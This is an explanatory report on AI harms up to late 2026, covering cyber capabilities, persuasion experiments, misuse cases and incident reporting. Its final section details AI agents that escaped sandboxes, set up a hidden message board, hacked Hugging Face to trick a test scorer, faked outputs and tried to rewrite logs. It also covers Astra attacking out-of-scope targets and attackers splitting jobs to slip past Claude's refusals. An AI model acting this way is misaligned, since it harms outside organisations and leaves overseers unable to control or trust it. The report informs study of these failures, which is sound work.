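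In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own framework. The level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out a whole attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

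A company has mixed reasons for making such an announcement, because it advertises the product but also commits the company to expensive safeguards. Some outside evidence supports the announcement. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports substantial improvement on the easy, medium and hard challenges. Astra solved none of the challenges in the top category, Elite, so human experts may still have an advantage on the most difficult targets.

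### Attacks that nobody ordered

In all of these tests, the model had instructions to attack. AISI also ran simulations to see whether models would go beyond their instructions. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to rule them out. It often requested permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval.

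However, OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning it behaves more as its developers intend. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both results may be right. A model can behave better in everyday software work and worse in a security exercise, where the task is to attack systems and the limits are easy to overstep. Greater skill may also explain part of the rise in completed attacks, although AISI found that Astra engaged in more unauthorised activity of other kinds too. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block attacks, and it warns that Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation. A model might overstep its limits more often if it treats the exercise as unreal, or less often if it treats it as a test of its behaviour.

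AI agents had already broken into real systems that summer, so few people could dismiss the simulations as unrealistic. Better hospital passwords seem like a poor response to a model that ignores its instructions.

### Persuasion and fraud

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, ordinary people by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3.

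The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after two long sessions studying how the AI had beaten them, they did only slightly better and still trailed it by about four points. None of the 275 human persuaders clearly outdid the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

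In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave about 21p more on average than those who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more. The fundraisers came from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Talking to AI also had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Someone trying to swing an election would therefore have to reach people shortly before they vote, or keep talking to them. Reaching them would be harder than in the experiments, which paid people to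 take part.

Fading is much less of a problem for a fraudster, who needs the victim to believe a story only until the money has gone. But the donation experiment didn't test fraud, because the charity was real and the money was a small bonus that participants had just been given. A fraudster has to find victims, win their trust under a false identity and get the payment past a bank. AISI has developed a way to measure how much text-based models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, which is closer to what the police would want to know.

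Persuasive AI could also affect how people interpret a disaster. If a model helped cause one, its developer could use persuasive AI to argue that something else was to blame, and campaigners for a halt to AI development could use it to argue that the model was.

### What a halt at the frontier would leave in place

Even if the Zero Energy result persuaded the American government to stop its leading companies from training more capable models, people could still use capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found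 GLM-5.2's overall abilities comparable to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a similar gap.

If the delay stayed at about six months, foreign developers of open-weight models could catch up with the halted American frontier in that time and then pass it. They might take longer, because some of their progress probably comes from studying what the leading companies release. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC nevertheless expects open-weight models to be about as good at hacking as Astra sometime in 2027.

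A worldwide halt would prevent that, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no laboratory can enforce a safeguard once the files are public. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of open-weight models. These models are also cheap to use. A long attempt at The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5.

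A halt would do little about crimes that today's models already make easier. It would prevent misuse of models that nobody has built yet, and that benefit could be large. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the next flagship model solved it in every completed run. A worldwide halt between those two models would have kept this ability from criminals and given hospitals more time to repair their networks.

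Biology may be different, since AISI measured the gap only for hacking. Developers of open-weight models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training by a user might undo it.

The delay also affects whom people would blame. If a criminal group used a downloaded model from a foreign company, the leading American developers could truthfully say that their own models played no part. Legislators might then restrict open release, which would limit some developers but leave the frontier companies free to continue, with less competition.

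The table compares the projects. It leaves out autonomous weapons, which armed forces mostly test in secret.

| Project | Measured effect of AI | Quality of the evidence | Missing steps before real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a known biological weapon | About 1.4 times the success per task for beginners, possibly none; no gain on the main outcome | Fair: a randomised trial, but with few successes and mid-2025 models | Materials, a laboratory, a dangerous agent and a way to spread it |
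| Developing a novel biological weapon | No public measurement | Poor: companies' judgements from indirect tests | Nearly all the practical work |
| Breaking into a company network | The newest models succeed alone in every completed run; uplift to human attackers unmeasured | Good for ability in simulation, weak for real networks | Getting past the model's safeguards, entering the network and evading its defenders |
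| Exploiting unknown flaws in hardened software | Several successes by Astra, but none on Irregular's Elite challenges | Fair: the developer's own tests and one outside evaluator | Access to an unrestricted model, and a victim with the same flaw |
| Changing political opinions | 4.6 points more than elite debaters at first; 1.5 more than human persuaders after about ten months | Good: large experiments planned in advance, with paid volunteers | Reaching people and keeping their attention |
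| Fraud | No direct measurement; AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers | Poor for fraud, because the charity was real | Finding victims, winning trust under a false identity and collecting the money |

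## Harm done by people using AI

People have already used AI to spy on governments, extort money from companies, make sexual images of strangers and choose targets in war. AI companies and legislatures have mostly responded with account bans, product changes and rules on particular uses. None of these harms seems to have led directly to a legal limit on developing more capable models.

### Espionage and extortion

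In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

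The operators told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. They split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

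Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based partly on requests arriving at several a second, faster than anyone could type. That percentage doesn't show how much Claude added to what the group could do, because the group might have managed all the work by hand. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more useful comparison in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, saying that without Claude the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. He added that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. So AI seems to have saved a skilled group a lot of labour, but the campaign is much weaker evidence that AI would let an unskilled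 group do the same.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Klein said the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated. Another researcher, quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, called the whole thing "a marketing stunt". SC Media listed the corroboration that security experts usually expect, such as statements from victims and governments, and noted that its absence didn't make the claims false. Most objections are about how much AI mattered, and few critics seem to doubt that the intrusions happened.

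According to The Stack, Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent AI regulation, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture here means rules that protect big companies from competition. Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its detection. In its own write-up, it also asked why it should keep developing such models, and answered that defenders need the same abilities.

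The evidence that an intruder used Claude to breach nine Mexican government agencies in late 2025 and early 2026 came from outside the AI companies. Gambit Security, an Israeli firm, found the intruder's conversations with Claude and said the intruder had stolen about 150 gigabytes of data, including material relating to 195 million taxpayer records. The speed of the code changes also suggested that the intruder had used AI. But several of the agencies denied being breached, and the public is unlikely to get angry about a breach that the agencies say didn't happen. Anthropic banned the accounts, and Mexico passed no law on AI development in response.

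The closest real case to the hospital attack described at the start is an extortion campaign reported in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). The criminal behind it used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, some of them in healthcare and the emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Another criminal in the report, who had only basic coding skills, sold ransomware that AI had written. Neither case is known to have caused any deaths.

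Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number depends on how well the company detects misuse as well as how much there is, and it leaves out criminals who use other models. Anthropic's later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) collects cases of seven kinds of harm. CyberScoop highlights a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* also reports cases involving state surveillance and weapons software. According to WDBO, Anthropic also said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, but cautioned that its examples were the most notable and not typical.

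People who distrust AI companies can easily dismiss these disclosures. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic keeps making claims nobody can verify. On the other side, it quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said in a recent post that AI threatened the economy, privacy, democracy and children's well-being, a list that did not include biological weapons.

### Two attacks on water systems

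On 27 July 2026, a worker in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, found that a pump supplying the water tower had stopped. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, and nobody lost water, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. The state found malicious activity at more than 30 water systems that week. It counted a system as "impacted" if investigators found any such activity, even if the water kept running, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*.

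Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents. The official notice, FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), describes a simple method. The attackers used the internet to reach small Rockwell Automation industrial computers that monitor and control equipment such as pumps. They locked the operators out by changing the computers' addresses and passwords. Some systems lost pressure or flooded, and officials in some places told residents to boil their water. Many of the devices were protected only by an unchanged factory password, according to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026).

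The notice doesn't mention AI. But on 19 August NSA (2026), the American signals-intelligence agency, and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. This was mostly reconnaissance and testing, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) then reported that the AI-generated script targeted a device that had "played a key role" in the water attacks. Industrial controllers in general did play that role, but the FBI had seen the July attacks only on Rockwell controllers, not Siemens ones. A reader could easily conclude that AI had shut down Braham's pump, but no public evidence shows this. Attackers who had AI tools in August may well have had them in July, but the July method didn't require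 them.

It was also unclear who was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) reported that American spy agencies suspected Iran. Investigators also considered whether somebody was posing as Iran during its war with the United States. The homeland security secretary later told Congress that Iranian and pro-Iranian groups were increasingly targeting water and several other sectors, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*.

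AI's role in an earlier intrusion at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, is much less in doubt. VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* summarises an investigation by Dragos, an industrial security firm. Claude helped to plan the intrusion, identified a platform close to the plant's control systems as a valuable target and generated lists of passwords to try. None of them worked. Dragos, as quoted by Claw Times, said the attacker had "no prior objective" of reaching industrial controls. Claude apparently suggested a more dangerous target than the intruder had in mind, and that kind of help could matter a great deal to an amateur. But the attempt failed and few people heard of it.

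After the American attacks, the water utilities' association asked Congress for more security funding. Under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency had tried to require basic precautions, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, doubts that another attack would be enough to get the sector secured. If an attack doesn't lead a town to change a factory-set password, it seems unlikely to stop the training of more capable AI.

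### Fraud

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, joined a video call with convincing fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and then sent the fraudsters about $25 million. The police and the company both confirmed that the video was fake, so AI's role is unusually clear. But few people feel sorry for a multinational that loses money, and the obvious remedy was to confirm large payments by another route.

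Total losses are much larger, but harder to connect to AI. In 2024, Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI's internet crime centre, a third more than the year before. That total covers every kind of online crime, including scams that need only an email. If, for example, fraudsters used AI in crimes that made up a tenth of the losses, those crimes would account for about $1.7 billion. AI would have caused less than that, because some of the victims would also have believed a scam written by a person. Official totals can therefore show that fraud is growing, but not how much AI adds to it.

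One rule did come quickly. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission declared that an existing law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. Like California in the Cruise case, it already had the power to act. The ruling restricted the use of AI-generated voices in phone calls but did not stop companies from developing better ones.

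### Deaths and mental crises linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI after finding his long conversations with ChatGPT. More families have sued since then.

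The conversations make it easy to show that AI was involved, because a jury can read what the chatbot wrote. A jury could not tell from a virus whether AI had helped make it. It is harder to prove that a chatbot caused a death. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Setzer's mother and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused those deaths.

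The cases changed products and laws within about two years:

- Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.
- OpenAI added parental controls. It also removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in several of the lawsuits, from ChatGPT in February 2026, by which time it had released more capable ones.
- New York and California required companion chatbots to respond safely to users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law also lets people sue if a violation injures them.
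- Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy.

These are substantial responses to a small number of deaths, and they came because the victims were identified and had parents and lawyers. They can also affect how companies train models. OpenAI, for example, trained newer models to respond better to people in distress. But a model can improve in this way while becoming more capable, and these laws don't limit capability.

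### Sexual images made without consent

Around New Year 2026, thousands of X users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. At the peak, Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, according to a figure from the research group AI Forensics cited in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). Much of this happened publicly on X, so it was clear that AI had made the pictures and which company's AI it was.

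The event came close to meeting every condition campaigners have proposed for a warning shot. It was sudden, visceral and clearly caused by AI, and it produced hostility. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and X restricted the feature. The European Union then amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026.

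Yet people directed this hostility, too, at a use of AI. Other companies' image generators generally refused such requests, so people could see that xAI had made a choice and could make a different one. A ban on using AI to undress people in images also places very little burden on developers who never wanted that business. They may have to filter training data or block certain requests, but they can still train larger models. When a company can switch off the feature that causes a harm, angry people will reasonably demand that it do so.

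### AI in war

The people who suffer most from military AI usually can't vote in the countries that use it. In April 2024, the magazine +972 interviewed Israeli intelligence officers and reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds checking each target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders can't examine the targeting records, so they can't tell how many deaths resulted from the system's output.

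Armies have a strong reason to want more military AI. The American military's Maven system, which combines sensor data to find targets, has an estimated 80,000 users. Image recognition reportedly made targeting about ten times faster, and language models then made it another five times faster. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces took a position using only uncrewed machines. People still steer many of these machines by remote control, so footage of a robot isn't always evidence about AI. But Ukraine's general staff credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30%, and a government that believes that figure will order more of them.

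A government that benefits from AI can also turn against a company that limits its use. In early 2026, the US Defense Department insisted that Anthropic allow any lawful military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions expressing concern about autonomous weapons, but they are not binding.

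### Has AI made a mass killing possible?

No confirmed mass-casualty attack by criminals or terrorists has depended on AI, though some attackers have used it. Police said the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The bomber of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had consulted an AI chat program. Only the attacker died in each case. People built bombs long before chatbots existed, so neither case shows that the attacker needed a chatbot.

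War is a partial exception, because strikes that AI helped plan may have killed large numbers of people. But the armies involved already had the bombs and intelligence to attack without it. AI may have changed how many targets they hit and how carefully anyone checked them. Those changes could matter a great deal to the people being bombed, but no public evidence establishes how much.

### How officials might sort these cases

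Gomez and colleagues, most of whom work with a volunteer research programme on AI governance, wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. An official would first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the rules covered the case. The official would immediately escalate any case involving help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's files, or a developer's loss of control, even if nobody had yet been harmed. For other cases, the official would look for related incidents and then judge how severe the damage was, how far it had spread across borders, whether it was permanent, and whether a near miss had revealed a wider weakness.

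They tried the criteria on ten incidents. "Escalate" means governments should coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. The table paraphrases the reasons.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | Meets a condition for immediate escalation |
| Sexual images made with Grok | Escalate | Severe when taken together |
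| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when taken together |
| Fake news funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Linked incidents in several countries, hard to undo |
| Russian-aligned websites written to influence AI training data | Escalate | Linked incidents in several countries, hard to undo |
| Exposed user database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
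| AI agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Sign of a wider risk |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's part unconfirmed |
| Israeli targeting systems | Discard | Existing rules exclude military uses |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI might have detected the danger but did not cause it |

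The criteria exclude some of the cases that frighten people. The alleged poison plot and the school shooting both fail the first question. Yet after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to explain why it had banned the killer's account months earlier without telling the police. The criteria test whether AI caused the harm, but the ministers wanted to know whether the company could have prevented it. A company can therefore face a political reaction to deaths that its model did not contribute to.

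The grading also involves more judgement than the flowchart shows. The Grok images and the chatbot cases each scored three out of five in several categories of harm, below the four that counts as severe. Gomez and colleagues escalate both cases anyway because they judge the combined harm to be severe, but they concede that their scale has no method for adding distress to loss of dignity. Somebody who thought the cases less serious could follow the same steps and issue an alert instead.

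Incident-reporting laws can leave more incidents unreported. Under California's law on frontier models, the theft of a model's files counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the developer may never learn whether it did. The law defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and none of the chatbot deaths would come near that threshold individually.

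### Why incident counts mislead

The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news coverage, accepts alleged harms as well as proven ones. That is sensible for a database meant to warn people, but a rising count may reflect more accusations or more news coverage rather than more harm. News stories can also contain errors before anyone submits them. CyberScoop, for instance, wrote that Anthropic claimed GTG-1002 had breached at least 30 organisations, when Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a handful of successful intrusions.

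What counts as one incident matters just as much. Gomez and colleagues combine four database entries into their single case of Russian fake news, then use one of those four again for their case about training data. All the Grok images share one entry, which adds as much to an annual total as a single faulty chatbot reply, even though the peak rate would produce about 160,000 images in a day.

Databases also miss harm that nobody reports, including fraud that embarrasses the victim, intrusions that a company conceals and military errors that remain secret. AI developers see many of the early signs, but they have little incentive to publish them.

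Some harms can't be counted as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of a mental health crisis. They apply it to psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts together, but OpenAI's figure covered only possible psychosis or mania, with a separate 0.15% for suicidal planning. The 0.07% estimate is alarming, but it doesn't measure harm done by ChatGPT, because many of its hundreds of millions of users would be in crisis in any given week even if they had never used a chatbot.

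Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harm the way banks treat fraud. Companies would agree on definitions, measure the usual rate continuously and report any abnormal rise. Reporting rises would be more informative than reporting a total, because a rise that followed the release of a new model would give investigators some reason to suspect the model. A report would also make a gradual harm news on a particular date. But the companies would have to supply the data, and if each one set its own normal rate, a company whose product had always harmed people at the same rate would have nothing to report.

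## AI agents that broke into real systems, and the pauses that followed

In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. The break-ins don't seem to have hurt anyone, but the companies responsible stopped some of their training for days or weeks. No company seems to have done that in response to fraud, espionage or deaths linked to chatbots.

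### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off their usual safeguards to find the limits of their abilities. Most of the agents involved in the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

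OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on these, which made up 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other during the breach.

The agents should not have been able to communicate with each other, but they had started doing so in training two months earlier, according to the technical report that OpenAI published the same day. On 8 May, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent couldn't open. While looking for a way round this, the agent left a file on an internal server that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May, agents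 were using what they had learned there to reach the internet.

Staff saw parts of this. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alarm led security staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server in the same way, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the server and it failed. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of the response still didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

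On 8 July, an agent set up a new message board after concluding that it couldn't solve its task honestly. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to obtain any flag by cheating. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the cheating and the attack. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the breach with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

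The attack started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's production systems and internal messaging. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The company found no sign that they had accessed any customer content other than five datasets, which seemed to be connected with hacking tests.

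Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. An alarm that day started an investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of the agents' role in the intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

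The number of other victims depends on whether using exposed credentials counts as hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had hacked four other services. OpenAI's technical report describes them exploiting flaws at only one service besides Hugging Face, and using exposed credentials to get into others.

### Why the agents did it

In the first weeks, most accounts described the agents' motives as fairly innocent. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face thought the agent was looking for the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) said the AI hadn't known it was hacking.

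METR and Redwood then read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked, so as to trick it. Most of the agents already had their flags. But some had read in a published paper about the test that the scorer also checks whether an agent exploited the intended flaw, and they expected it to catch them cheating. The agents spent days attacking a company to get past this check, which OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't include.

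None of these accounts describes an agent that wanted to do damage. But records that OpenAI published in August show that some of the agents knew they were hacking. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and considered carrying on for the sake of its task. A second stopped over the same worry, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". A developer can give clearer instructions to an agent that doesn't recognise hacking, but it is less obvious what to do about one that recognises it and goes ahead.

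The agents' written reasoning may not fully record why they acted. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained output that an agent had deliberately faked, though the fakes were crude tests that a reader would easily notice. Agents also tried to rewrite the logs of their actions. METR and Redwood saw no sign that the agents had altered the transcripts, and concluded that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

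The investigation was also small. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces its terms, under which three investigators worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices over six days. They studied almost nothing outside 7–13 July, which left out the message board in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and how well the company had responded. Critics wanted something closer to an air-accident inquiry, in which a neutral body has full access and writes what it likes. Some thought the law should force companies to accept such an inquiry after a serious incident. The Decoder reports that METR itself has since asked for independent investigations of the worst cases.

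OpenAI's explanation of the breach makes the problem look fixable. The instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT cut its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That test probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the breach in mind. Staff could also fail to act on an alert, as the on-call staff did on 27 June.

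### Other unauthorised intrusions

Other companies soon reported cases of their own. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in July and August, but those are the months when the companies reported them, and Anthropic's began in the spring. Cross also cites an AISI study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%).

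*OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent read non-public files on an internal Australian government server and wrote files to it, and that Australia began a forensic investigation.

The most revealing later case did almost no damage. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's August rules required staff to pause a run within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert unless they could show it was false. Either this alert didn't count as top priority or staff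 didn't follow the rule.

Nobody has a reliable count of break-ins by AI agents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times and had made only 27 of those cases public. The allegations are unproven, and most of the alleged cases may not have been successful attacks. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Both figures could be right, because the first is a count of events and the second is a count of organisations.

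### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's first pause began within days of the discovery, but the public heard about most of it on 18 August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The main pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and software rewards it for success. The table lists what OpenAI stopped between July and November.

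| What stopped | When | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | From July, for different lengths of time | The Hugging Face breach | OpenAI cleared the runs one by one, and many involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The breach, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking | Training resumed |
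| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment | The run went ahead |
| Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training had reached the internet | Training resumed without live internet access |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards | OpenAI still described it as held back on 18 November |

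The August pauses were partial. Smaller training runs, tests and customer products continued. OpenAI says the work caused great cost and delay, which outsiders can't check. The one figure it gave is that the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

The September pause was broader and has ended. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and let its staff use the frontier models again "11 days" after the pause began, according to the company, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched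 these weaknesses and decided to keep models in training off the live internet until it trusted its safeguards.

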